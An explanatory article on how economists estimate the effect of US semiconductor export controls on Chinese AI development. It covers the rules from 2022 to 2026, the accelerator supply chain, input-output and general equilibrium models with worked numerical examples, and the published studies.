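# Estimating the effects of semiconductor export controls with structural supply chain models

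## The controls, the chip supply chain and the quantity to be estimated

Semiconductor export controls are government rules that require companies to get a licence before selling certain chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the hardware behind modern AI. The Netherlands and Japan restrict some chipmaking machines under their own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues the American rules. BIS tightened them in December 2024 to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry, according to *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

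The first objective raises the question of whether the controls have delayed Chinese AI developers by a month, a year or hardly at all. Nobody can measure the delay directly, because there is no China without controls to compare against. Economists approach this kind of problem by modelling an economy or industry as a set of linked inputs, removing one input and calculating the effects downstream. Whether such models can estimate the delay depends on how AI chips are made, which steps the controls reach, and how losing chips slows AI development.

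### Making an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip package built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Engineers design it by laying out tens of billions of transistors with specialised software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, then prints the design onto silicon wafers and cuts them into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Nvidia's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The printing takes hundreds of steps. ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron make most of the other machines.

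SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic die. A packaging plant mounts the logic die and the HBM side by side so that data can move between them quickly. Server makers fit several finished accelerators into a machine with networking and cooling, and a data centre operator installs thousands of these machines. A shortage at any one step holds up everything after it. For example, a logic die is close to useless as an AI chip without HBM, so making more logic dies can't compensate for a shortage of HBM.

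US export controls now cover almost every step of the chip supply chain, partly because they apply to many goods made in other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad with American technology can need an American licence, which allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. Coverage of chipmaking equipment is less complete, because the December 2024 rules included many foreign-made tools but exempted those from the Netherlands and Japan, which license their own exports.

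A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would end that arrangement. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government opposes it on sovereignty grounds. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden took the Dutch side at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Modellers therefore have to decide which countries' controls to include. If a simulation removes American tools but leaves Dutch and Japanese ones on sale, Chinese factories in the model will switch suppliers and the estimated loss will be small.

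### What each control changed

The rules have moved often enough that "the effect of the controls" has no single meaning without a date. The main changes are these:

- October 2022. BIS required licences for the fastest AI chips and for equipment going to advanced Chinese factories. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) it drew the factory line at logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below with three-dimensional transistors, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips.
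- October 2023. BIS rewrote the chip threshold. The 2022 version had turned partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had answered with the A800 and H800, which were slower only in that respect. The new version dropped that test and caught both. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operate, as it set out in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
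- December 2024. BIS added HBM, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, its register of restricted buyers. Until then the controls had left a Chinese chip designer free to buy HBM abroad.
- April 2025. Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. It had designed this chip to fit under the 2023 threshold, with far less calculating power than an H100 but faster memory. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or its speed of connection to other chips. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences.
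- January 2026. BIS moved the much stronger Nvidia H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American users, and that no American order will wait because of them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
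- November 2026. BIS brought rented overseas compute, meaning accelerators in data centres outside China that Chinese companies use remotely, under the licensing system. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November.

The interim final rule on remote access closed a gap that dated from before the controls. In 2009 BIS advised that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Since November 2023, the overseas subsidiary of a Chinese company has needed a licence to receive advanced chips, a requirement BIS restated in May 2026 guidance described in the legal alert *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Before the remote access rule, however, the subsidiary could rent the same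 chips from a data centre that someone else owned.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, across one site or several linked ones. BIS computes this measure roughly by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, while developers train leading models on tens of thousands.

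Data centres that already served Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products and videos for users, so a Chinese company could run its recommender abroad and keep its accelerators at home for AI models. The rule also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though American-owned companies there can avoid it by meeting reporting conditions. Foundries and packaging plants face tighter presumptions about chips they make for designers in restricted places. BIS also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that it had never enforced, so estimates should not count it as a control in force.

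### From a rule to an AI model

An export control can slow Chinese AI development only through a chain of effects. The control cuts off Chinese companies' access to finished accelerators or to inputs for making them, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or lithography machines. The companies then have fewer accelerators than they would have had without the control, which lowers their installed compute, the total capacity of the accelerators available to them at a given time. As a result, their AI models reach a given level of ability later. The quantity to estimate is this delay, in months, and each step in the chain can reduce it.

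The text of a rule is a poor guide to the inputs China actually loses. *No Red Flags* (2026), by Nanos, Patel and Sherman of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China anyway. Buyers can also stock up before a rule takes effect. BIS has given this as its reason for acting quickly in 2022, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. A modeller can also overstate what China receives by assuming that chips open to licensing are actually shipped. H200 sales have been open to licensing since January 2026, but in November Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping the chip, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

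Further down the chain, a factory that loses access to one tool may use an older one at a higher cost per chip. A company short of accelerators at home may rent them abroad. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expected such rentals to supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 if nothing changed. Better algorithms can also get more out of the accelerators that remain.

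Economic models cover the early part of this chain. Input-output models and general equilibrium trade models, which simulate how prices and production adjust across a whole economy, estimate the output lost when an input is lost, usually in money. Models of the chip industry can also represent how manufacturers compete and learn. None of these economic models normally includes AI models as a product. Analysts usually cover the middle of the chain by counting components and chips, and they have to rely on research on AI training for the last link, from compute to capability. An estimate in months therefore requires combining several kinds of work, and an early mistake carries through to the end.

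To join them, analysts need a common unit, and they usually use the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. For calculating power, converting other chips into this unit is simple division. The H20 scores about 2,400 on BIS's measure, so it counts as roughly 0.15 of an H100. But the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does (4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35), and memory speed often matters more than calculating power when a trained model generates text. A fleet of H20s is therefore weak for training but much better for serving users. A single figure in H100-equivalents doesn't capture that difference, and the error is largest for the chips that Nvidia designed around the rules.

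### Measuring against a China without controls

Any estimate of the delay compares what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the controls. If by some date Chinese companies hold 1 million H100-equivalents but would otherwise have held 2 million, the controls have halved their installed compute. If that compute would have doubled every ten months with or without the controls, the companies are also ten months behind the counterfactual. Smuggling and commercial secrecy make the 1 million hard to measure, and the 2 million has to be estimated because it can't be observed.

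One way to estimate the effect of a control is to build a structural model, which describes how producers and buyers behave and can therefore be used to simulate a policy nobody has tried. The modeller specifies, for example, how much more a Chinese cloud company will pay for an Nvidia chip than for a Huawei one, and how quickly a foundry's costs fall with experience. The modeller fits these numbers to data or borrows them from earlier studies, solves the model with and without the control, and takes the difference between the results. This is the only approach that can estimate the effects of the MATCH Act before Congress votes on it. Its weakness is that the result can depend almost entirely on the assumptions. If the modeller assumes that Huawei's chips easily replace Nvidia's, the estimated effect of the controls will be small.

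A reduced-form study compares outcomes before and after a policy, or between affected and unaffected goods or firms, without a full model of behaviour. A researcher might compare China's imports of controlled chipmaking machines with its imports of uncontrolled ones, before and after October 2022. The method's main strength is that its evidence comes from real events. But if Chinese factories bought uncontrolled machines because they could not get controlled ones, the controls also raised imports in the comparison group, and the gap overstates the damage. If factories bought controlled machines early because they expected the rule, the "before" figure is too high. The method is also harder to apply to China's AI sector as a whole than to its thousands of goods and firms, because there is only one such sector to observe.

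*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, illustrates how much the estimated effect of controls depends on assumptions about China's own chip production. It projects the ratio of installed compute in the United States to the compute available to Chinese firms. Under strict enforcement and no H200 licences, the ratio in 2030 is 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows well. Under a looser policy, with Chinese companies renting from American cloud providers, the ratios are 5 to 1 and 3 to 1. Assuming American compute is the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves China with about 30% of the compute it would have had under the looser policy if its production grows slowly, and about 60% if it grows well.

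The popular argument that the controls must have failed because China still makes good models also lacks a counterfactual. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in the same week that BIS issued the November rule, using accelerators it had bought or rented before the rule. We cannot tell from the launch whether the model would have been better, or would have come out in the spring, if Alibaba could have bought freely. A shortage may also affect something other than a company's best model, since a developer can protect its main training run by cutting experiments or serving fewer users. Tencent told investors that the November rule would probably affect its training schedule.

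Chinese models trailed the best American ones before October 2022, so a gap today does not show that the controls work. Nor can an analyst estimate how many chips China would have had without the controls by adding lost Nvidia sales to today's total. With Nvidia's chips freely on sale, Chinese companies would presumably have bought fewer from Huawei, and Huawei's suppliers would have had less money and less practice. Critics of the controls therefore argue that restrictions speed up China's self-reliance. But Beijing has its own reasons to steer buyers away from American chips, so some of that Chinese production would have happened under any American policy.

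## Input-output models with fixed proportions

An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from every other industry in a year. Wassily Leontief turned such tables into a model by assuming that each industry buys inputs in fixed proportion to its output. In this model, if data centres double their output, they buy twice as many chips and twice as much electricity. This is among the simplest structural models of linked inputs, and an analyst can run it with little more than a published table.

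The standard input-output model is poorly suited to studying export controls because it traces changes in demand up the chain, from buyers to suppliers, whereas an embargo restricts supply and affects buyers further down. Economists have several ways to adapt the model to supply shocks, and each requires an assumption that matters a great deal for AI chips.

### The Leontief inverse

The table gives a year's sales, in billions of dollars, in an invented economy with two industries, chips and data centres. Each row shows who buys an industry's output, and each column shows what an industry buys.

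| | Bought by chipmakers | Bought by data centres | Bought by final customers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Data centre services | 20 | 40 | 140 | 200 |
| Wages, profits and other value added | 70 | 100 | | |
| Total | 100 | 200 | | |

Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total output gives the requirements per dollar. Data centres need 30 cents of chips (60/200) and 20 cents of services from other data centres for each dollar of services they produce. Chipmakers need 10 cents of chips and 20 cents of data centre services for each dollar of chips they produce. The matrix of these requirements is A = [0.1 0.3; 0.2 0.2], with a semicolon between the rows.

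Let x be the list of total outputs and f the list of purchases by final customers. What the industries sell to each other is then Ax, and total output is

x = Ax + f

Moving Ax to the left-hand side gives (I − A)x = f, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Solving for output gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. In the example, I − A = [0.9 −0.3; −0.2 0.8], and its inverse is about [1.21 0.45; 0.30 1.36].

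The 0.45 in the top row means that chip output rises by about $4.5 billion if final customers want $10 billion more data centre services. To supply them, data centres buy $3 billion of chips, plus $2 billion of services from each other. Producing those chips and services takes another $0.9 billion of chips. Each further round is smaller, and all the rounds together add up to about $4.5 billion of chips.

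The inverse does not give the effect of losing chips on data centres, because the model assumes that supplies are unlimited and so a data centre can never run short. The 0.30 in the bottom row is the extra data centre output for each extra dollar of chips that final customers buy, and it is above zero only because chipmakers rent computing. If an analyst entered an embargo as a $10 billion fall in final demand for chips, the model would show data centres losing $3 billion of business, all of it because chipmakers would rent less computing.

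### Ways of turning the model round

One option is to work with prices instead of quantities, so that the effect runs from chips to data centres, as it should. The price of an industry's output equals the cost of its inputs plus its value added per dollar, v. This gives p = A′p + v, and so p = (I − A′)⁻¹v, where A′ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose the controls force chipmakers to use older machines, which adds 10 cents of cost to each dollar of chips. The formula then gives price rises of about 12% for chips and 4.5% for data centres.

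The standard objection to this version is that it holds quantities fixed. Data centres buy as many chips as before, however much the price rises, and pass the whole increase on to their customers. *On Math versus Econ in Input-Output Models* (Oosterhaven 2025) argues that leaving out market responses makes the estimated impacts too large. Export controls are also hard to model this way because a ban has no price. The analyst has to choose a price increase to represent it, perhaps the premium that smugglers charge.

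Ambica Ghosh proposed an alternative, supply-driven model in 1958, which divides each sale by the seller's total output instead of the buyer's. In the example, chipmakers sell 10% of their output to each other and 60% to data centres, while data centres sell 10% of theirs to chipmakers and 20% to each other, which gives B = [0.1 0.6; 0.1 0.2]. Ghosh held these shares fixed, so output depends on the value added available to each industry according to x′ = v′(I − B)⁻¹, where v now stands for total value added and the primes denote row vectors. If an embargo on machines halves chipmakers' value added from $70 billion to $35 billion, data centre output falls from $200 billion to about $168 billion.

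Chip output has dropped to about $58 billion, and the data centres' 60% share of that is $35 billion. They now produce 84% of their old output with 58% of their old chips, and nothing in the model explains how. In Ghosh's version, any input can fully replace any other. Oosterhaven calls this unacceptable and gives the example of "new cars without engines". Ghosh had in mind a planned economy with severe excess demand and a government that rationed supplies, according to IMPLAN's *Comparison to Demand-Driven I-O Models* (2025), a guide from a company that sells input-output software. A Chinese government that rationed scarce accelerators would come closer to that setting than an ordinary market does, but it still could not make data centres run without them. In 1997 Erik Dietzenbacher proposed reading Ghosh's formula as a model of values with fixed quantities, which keeps the mathematics valid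 but turns the formula back into a price model.

Analysts of trade restrictions most naturally use hypothetical extraction. They delete an industry, or some of its sales, from the table, recalculate everyone's output and take the difference as the effect. *Expanding Extractions* (Dietzenbacher and Lahr, 2013) extended the method to the closure of a single plant and to partial removals, which include embargoes. If the chipmakers are in one country and the data centres in another, a ban on the $60 billion of chip sales between them can be modelled by setting the 0.3 in A to zero and solving again. Chip output falls by two thirds, to $33 billion. Data centre output falls by only 8%, to $183 billion, even though the data centres have lost every chip they used to buy, and this fall comes only from chipmakers renting less computing.

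An unstated assumption explains this seemingly absurd result. When an analyst extracts an industry from a national table, the calculation implicitly replaces the missing inputs with extra imports (Dietzenbacher, van Burken and Kondo 2019). A table that covers the whole world has no outside source of imports, so Dietzenbacher and colleagues argue that the analyst must state how much each remaining country supplies instead. *An extension of the hypothetical extraction method* (Guerra and Sancho 2024) adds the price changes that follow when buyers switch between domestic and imported products, which the usual procedure ignores. Both changes help, but the analyst must still specify in advance whether Chinese buyers can replace Nvidia's accelerators, and at what cost, which is most of what an estimate of the controls is supposed to find out.

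### The scarcest input

Leontief's assumption of fixed proportions also has a much blunter use. If a product needs its inputs in fixed amounts and nothing can stand in for them, the scarcest input sets output:

output = min(input 1 / requirement 1, input 2 / requirement 2, …)

Economists call production with fixed input proportions Leontief production. It uses the same input requirements as the Leontief inverse but treats them as limits on output. If each dollar of services requires 30 cents of chips, data centres that can get $30 billion of chips cannot produce more than $100 billion of services, regardless of demand. Under a complete embargo with no other source of chips, they produce nothing. The three quantity methods therefore give very different answers for the same input-output table and ban.

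| Method | Data centre output after the ban (before: $200 billion) | What happens to the missing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, demand-driven | $183 billion (−8%) | Another supplier replaces them in full |
| Extraction, supply-driven (Ghosh) | $125 billion (−37.5%) | Data centres do without them and use what is left |
| Scarcest input | 0 (−100%) | Nothing replaces them |

In practice, data centres would keep running the chips they already own, so the zero is better read as a limit on new capacity. The assumption of fixed proportions is quite plausible for chip manufacturing. The OECD counts more than a thousand process steps in making semiconductors and up to 500 specialised chemicals for some of them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites these figures to argue that losing one input can halt output far downstream.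 Alternative sellers are also few. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, puts the market for cloud computing at 1,410 on a concentration index, memory at 4,174, advanced packaging at 8,100 and lithography at the maximum. High concentration means that a buyer who loses one seller will struggle to find another, but the index doesn't measure whether the buyer can redesign the product to need less of the input.

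An accelerator makes the formula concrete. All the numbers here are invented, and real estimates of China's supplies of logic dies and HBM belong with the component accounts later on. Suppose each accelerator needs 2 logic dies, 8 HBM stacks and 1 slot on a packaging line. In one year the manufacturer can get:

- 1.6 million logic dies, enough for 800,000 accelerators
- 3.2 million HBM stacks, enough for 400,000
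- 700,000 packaging slots, enough for 700,000

Output is 400,000 accelerators because HBM runs out first, so another million logic dies would not increase it. Every 8 additional HBM stacks would add one accelerator until the manufacturer had 5.6 million stacks, at which point packaging would become the limit.

This makes it hard to quantify the effect of a single control. In this example, a ban that halved the supply of logic dies would not reduce output, since the remaining 800,000 dies are enough for 400,000 accelerators. A ban that cut HBM by a quarter would reduce output by 100,000 accelerators. If the manufacturer later found plenty of HBM, the same restriction on dies would reduce output too. The effect of the December 2024 rule on HBM thus depends on how many dies Chinese companies could make or smuggle in the year in question, so no single figure can hold across years.

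The effects of several controls are not additive. Suppose one rule cuts the supply of logic dies by 60%, to 640,000, which is enough for 320,000 accelerators. Alone, it reduces output by 80,000 accelerators. Suppose another rule halves the HBM supply, which alone reduces output by 200,000. Together they also reduce output by 200,000, because HBM is still the tightest input and the lost dies would have gone unused. Estimating each rule separately and summing the results would overstate the loss by 40%.

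The usual objection to the formula is that manufacturers can change the proportions of their inputs. An engineer short of HBM can put 6 stacks on each accelerator instead of 8, and the same 3.2 million stacks then yield about 533,000 accelerators, each with less memory. Whether that counts as a third more output depends on the work, since the extra accelerators would help little with jobs that fill the memory and a lot with jobs limited by calculating speed. A modeller can include several designs in the formula and let the manufacturer choose among them, but must then know which designs are feasible and how well each one performs.

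The scarcest-input formula sets the elasticity of substitution to zero, while demand-driven extraction treats buyers as able to switch suppliers without limit. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and general equilibrium trade models cover that range.

### What applied studies have estimated

*A Study on the Economic Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Semiconductors* (Park and Liu, 2023) is the best-known application of extraction to the chip controls. It uses the Asian Development Bank's multi-regional table for 2019, which records sales between industries in different countries. The table has no separate semiconductor industry, so Park and Liu split one out of electrical and electronic equipment. They then extracted U.S. semiconductor sales to China and used the reverse procedure, hypothetical expansion, to increase the sales of countries that might replace the United States as a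 supplier.

The estimated losses are tiny. GDP falls by at most 0.0124 parts per thousand in the United States and 0.00089 in China, or about $260 million and $12 million given 2019 GDP of roughly $21 trillion and $14 trillion. The Chinese loss would buy around 400 H100s at $30,000 each. Japan, South Korea and European countries gain because they replace American suppliers.

The finding that America loses more than China warrants caution. In the two-industry example above, extraction also hurt the seller far more than the buyer. It would do so for almost any pair of industries, because the seller loses customers while the method assumes that the buyer finds replacement supplies. The Chinese industries that Park and Liu find hardest hit include chemicals, metal products, wholesale trade and finance. Most of these look like suppliers to electronics factories rather than users of advanced chips,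 as expected from a method that traces effects up the supply chain. The assumption that allies replace American supplies is also less plausible now that controls reach some South Korean, Dutch and Japanese products.

Input-output analysis does better at estimating what the controls cost the countries that impose them. A company that loses its Chinese customers faces a fall in demand, which the Leontief inverse is designed to trace back through suppliers. In a Korean-language report, Park, Min and Lee (2022) of the Hyundai Research Institute used the OECD's inter-country tables for 2018 to estimate the value added that exporters would lose. They assumed that the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would cut their exports of electronics and communications equipment to China by 70%, based on the 71% fall in American exports to Russia between February and June 2022.

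South Korea loses $60.1 billion in this scenario, or 3.5% of its GDP, Taiwan loses $33.3 billion, or 5.5%, and the United States loses $12.9 billion, or about 0.1%. The scenario is a much broader ban than any government has imposed. The estimates leave out the knock-on effects on other industries and do not cover China.

The same goes for the multiplier in *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF reasons that lost sales to China mean fewer jobs at American chip companies, and applies an industry estimate that each chip job supports 5.7 more elsewhere in the economy. The estimated job losses may matter to a legislator weighing costs against benefits, but the benefit of slowing China has to be estimated separately.

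The most careful attempt to trace an effect down the supply chain is Deseatnicov and Fukao's *U.S. Export Controls and the Restructuring of Global Values Chains* (2024), which examines whether American controls had raised production costs in China enough to drive Japanese companies out. Fukao and Deseatnicov explain in a later column that they went through 61 documents in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules, and matched each controlled item to the ten-digit product codes of American trade statistics. They added one to a product's count for each tightening and subtracted one for each relaxation. They then used these counts to build an index for each industry of how much the controls had reduced the variety of imported inputs.

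Their theory is that a factory with fewer varieties of input to choose from has higher costs. To follow those costs through the economy, they combined the index with a world input-output table and a detailed Chinese one. This captures both the direct effect on factories that buy controlled parts and the indirect effect on factories whose suppliers buy them. The method resembles the price version of Leontief's model, in which costs pass from sellers to buyers. The resulting export controls index for 2021 is highest for makers of computers, communications equipment and electronic equipment.

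Deseatnicov and Fukao then used Japanese government survey data on manufacturing affiliates from 2017 to 2021 to estimate how the index relates to the probability that an affiliate leaves China, controlling for wages, capital costs, productivity and the affiliate's size. A rise of one standard deviation in the index is associated with an increase of up to 2.52 percentage points in the probability of exit, depending on the version of the model. The link is strongest in communications and electronics.

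This is better evidence than an extraction exercise, because real companies made the decisions and the estimate could have come out at zero. It is still a correlation, from a period when Chinese competitors were gaining on Japanese companies in the same industries and the pandemic was disrupting factories everywhere. The method also counts minor and major amendments equally. For AI, the larger limits are that the data end before October 2022 and that the outcome is the departure of Japanese factories, many of which may have made nothing related to AI. No one has a method for converting the estimate of 2.52 percentage points into months of delay.

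Deseatnicov and Fukao used input-output tables only to measure how exposed each industry is, which the tables do reasonably well, and estimated the size of the response from the data. The same approach could rank Chinese industries by their exposure to the later chip rules, but it would need an outcome that is closer to AI than factory closures and that researchers can observe in many companies at once.

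### Why published tables fit AI chips badly

Published tables group products into broad industries, and AI accelerators are a small part of any of them. Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues built new OECD tables that separate semiconductors from the rest of information technology, which improves on the tables available to Park and Liu. Even in the new tables, an H100 shares an industry with the chips in washing machines. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country buys $500 billion of electronics a year, of which $10 billion is accelerators. A complete ban on accelerators then enters the table as a 2% cut in electronics. The model spreads that cut across carmakers, phone makers and data centres, so data centres appear almost unharmed even though they have lost their entire supply of accelerators.

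The official categories also differ because customs officials classify goods to collect tariffs and count trade, while BIS writes its controls around performance and use. Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, had to build their own correspondence between the two sets of codes, partly with machine learning, because no official one existed. They also report that only $1.1 billion of the $153.8 billion of American exports to China in 2022, or 0.72%, went under a BIS licence, and an industry total can hide changes in a flow that small.

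Input-output tables measured in money can also hide physical shortages. If controls double the price of an accelerator and Chinese buyers get half as many, the table shows the same spending and the same requirement per dollar as before. A price model gives almost no weight to a chemical that makes up a tenth of a cent of each dollar of chip costs, even though the factory cannot run without it. The scarcest-input formula avoids both problems by counting dies, stacks and slots, but statistics offices do not publish tables in those units.

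National accountants treat a machine that lasts more than a year as an investment, which they record in the final demand column. Input-output tables therefore count a chip as an input to the server maker, but do not count the server as an input to the data centre that buys it. In a published table, the 0.3 in the invented example, which links chips to computing services, would be close to zero. The standard matrix thus leaves out the link that matters most for AI. Economists can restore it with separate data on which industries buy which capital goods, but those data are usually coarser than the tables.

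These problems are worse because the studies above use tables for 2018 and 2019, and the model treats the proportions in them as fixed. In those years Chinese companies bought far fewer chips for AI than they do now, and Huawei still had access to TSMC. No country's official table includes smuggled accelerators, and a Chinese company's rental of chips in Malaysia would appear, if at all, as an import of computer services.

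### A proposal for compute accounts

Since the published tables fail, one option is to build a better one, as Tom Hwang, an economist at Canada's Privy Council Office who used to build input-output models at Statistics Canada, proposed in 2026. He argued that a restriction on chip exports is an upstream supply shock like a steel tariff, and that economists have long had the tools to trace such a shock through cloud providers and model developers to the users of their products. He wrote that nobody was building the equivalent for AI compute, and that the debate relied instead on static estimates of capacity, which leave out the response of investment and the search for substitutes.

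Hwang's example was an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute produced in 2026 as China if it exported no chips, and as little as 1.2 times if it sold H200s without restriction. He accepted this as a first approximation but thought it omitted the effect on Huawei's competitive position and on the price of cloud computing in Southeast Asia. He wanted governments to start with "compute accounts", modelled on national accounts, which would track where computing capacity is, who buys it and what they use it for.

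Hwang did not lay out the rows and columns. A physical version would presumably have a row for each item in the chain, and each row would have to balance. For HBM in China, the balance for a year might be:

opening stocks + domestic production + legal imports + smuggled imports = stacks built into accelerators + stacks lost in packaging + closing stocks

Similar rows would cover logic dies, packaging slots, finished accelerators and rented overseas compute. Balancing the rows is useful in itself, because an analyst who believes that Chinese companies made a million accelerators in a year then has to explain where 8 million HBM stacks came from.

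One reader of Hwang's proposal doubted that the data exist to build a good model. Little is known publicly about which companies, especially in China, rent which chips from which cloud providers, or in what volumes. The reader also thought that analysts know very little about how much smugglers carry or how easily one input replaces another. In the reader's view, analysts know more than they used to about total chip sales but still little about the buyers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports this doubt, noting that researchers have studied the layers of the AI industry separately, in units that don't match, and often with proprietary data.

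The reply is strongest for the lower half of the chain, where thousands of companies rent and share computing. Licence applications under the November 2026 rule on remote access may give BIS some of the missing information about large overseas data centres, though the agency is not obliged to publish it. Higher up, a handful of companies make the dies and the memory, and rough estimates can be enough to identify the bottleneck. In the invented accelerator example, HBM would still be the scarcest input even if its true supply were 75% higher than the estimate. Estimates of output are more sensitive to error, because while HBM is the limit, a 20% error in the number of stacks becomes a 20% error in the number of accelerators.

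Hwang's larger aim is to simulate how investment and buying patterns respond to a new rule. This requires estimates of substitution elasticities, which his critic said nobody has. A model with fixed proportions avoids the need for these estimates only by assuming that the elasticities are all zero.

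## General equilibrium trade models

General equilibrium trade models let the modeller choose the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers switch between suppliers or inputs. Prices then adjust until every market clears. A country that loses a supplier pays more, buys less and turns to other suppliers, and its own wages and exports change as a result.

Large general equilibrium trade models are called computable general equilibrium (CGE) models. Cheong, Lim and Ryu, in *Containing China versus Choking the Asian Economy*, describe a CGE model as a set of equations joined to a database that fits them. Trade economists also use smaller "quantitative trade models", which work in much the same way but have fewer components and need less data.

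### Building and solving a model

*A Quantitative Analysis of the US–China Trade Tension* (Ning, Qin and Ma, 2025) presents a model built to study tariffs, which also includes a rough version of a chip ban. Few models of the US–China conflict are explained as fully.

Households in the model spend a fixed share of their income on each industry's products. Within an industry, they choose between versions from different countries, which they regard as similar but not identical. Trade economists call this the Armington assumption, after Paul Armington, who proposed it in 1969. Without it, every buyer would buy only from the cheapest country, and a 1% tariff could eliminate a trade flow.

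Firms buy inputs in two stages, called nests. A Chinese electronics factory first combines American, Korean, Chinese and other components into a single electronics bundle, then combines that bundle with labour and similar bundles from other industries. Each nest has its own elasticity of substitution. Ning and colleagues set the elasticity between labour and materials at 0.5, so the two are poor substitutes. The median elasticity between countries of origin is 8.56 for intermediate goods and 5.87 for final goods. At 8.56, a 10% rise in the price of American components relative to Korean ones cuts the ratio of American to Korean components by 56%.

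The price of a component in China depends on the cost of making it abroad, the cost of shipping it and any tariff. The share of China's purchases that comes from country i is then

share of i = (tᵢcᵢ)^(1−θ) / sum over all countries m of (tₘcₘ)^(1−θ)

where c is the production cost, t is the combined mark-up for shipping and tariffs, and θ is the elasticity between countries of origin. Two conditions close the model. Each industry's sales must equal what buyers everywhere spend on its products, and employers in each country must use all of its labour.

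The next step is to calibrate the model by choosing parameters that make it reproduce a real year's data exactly. Ning and colleagues used the OECD's inter-country input-output tables for 2020, grouped into 13 economies and 41 industries. The tables supply every cost and spending share but not the elasticities, which come from earlier studies of ordinary trade.

To simulate a policy, the modeller usually solves for changes instead of levels, with a method called exact hat algebra. If a hat marks the ratio of a new value to the old one, the formula above becomes

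new share = old share × (t̂ĉ)^(1−θ) / sum over all countries of [old share × (t̂ĉ)^(1−θ)]

The calculation doesn't require knowing how productive each country is, because the productivity terms cancel. The computer typically starts with a guess at the new wages, works out costs, shares and sales, and compares labour demand with supply. It then adjusts the guess and repeats until all the markets clear.

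In a model calibrated to observed trade shares, a supplier with a share of zero in the base year still has a share of zero after the policy, whatever happens to prices. Small suppliers can grow in such a model, but it can't predict the emergence of a new industry. A model calibrated to 2020 is therefore of little use for studying Chinese AI accelerators, which had barely begun to sell at the time.

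### Entering an export control

The simplest way to represent a ban is to set a trade cost so high that trade stops. Ning and colleagues multiplied the cost of shipping American electronics to China by 999. The OECD tables have no separate chip industry, so the researchers applied this increase to two whole industries: computer, electronic and optical equipment, and electrical equipment. In 2024, chips made up 33% of China's imports from the United States in the first industry and 53% in the second, so the simulated ban also removed a large amount of trade in other goods.

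In the model, a 30% American tariff on all Chinese goods lowers China's real income by 0.131%. Adding the electronics ban raises the loss only slightly, to 0.158%. The extra 0.027 percentage points come to about $4 billion a year, based on the size of China's economy in 2020. South Korea moves from a slight loss to a slight gain and Taiwan's loss halves, which suggests that they sell China much of what the United States no longer does.

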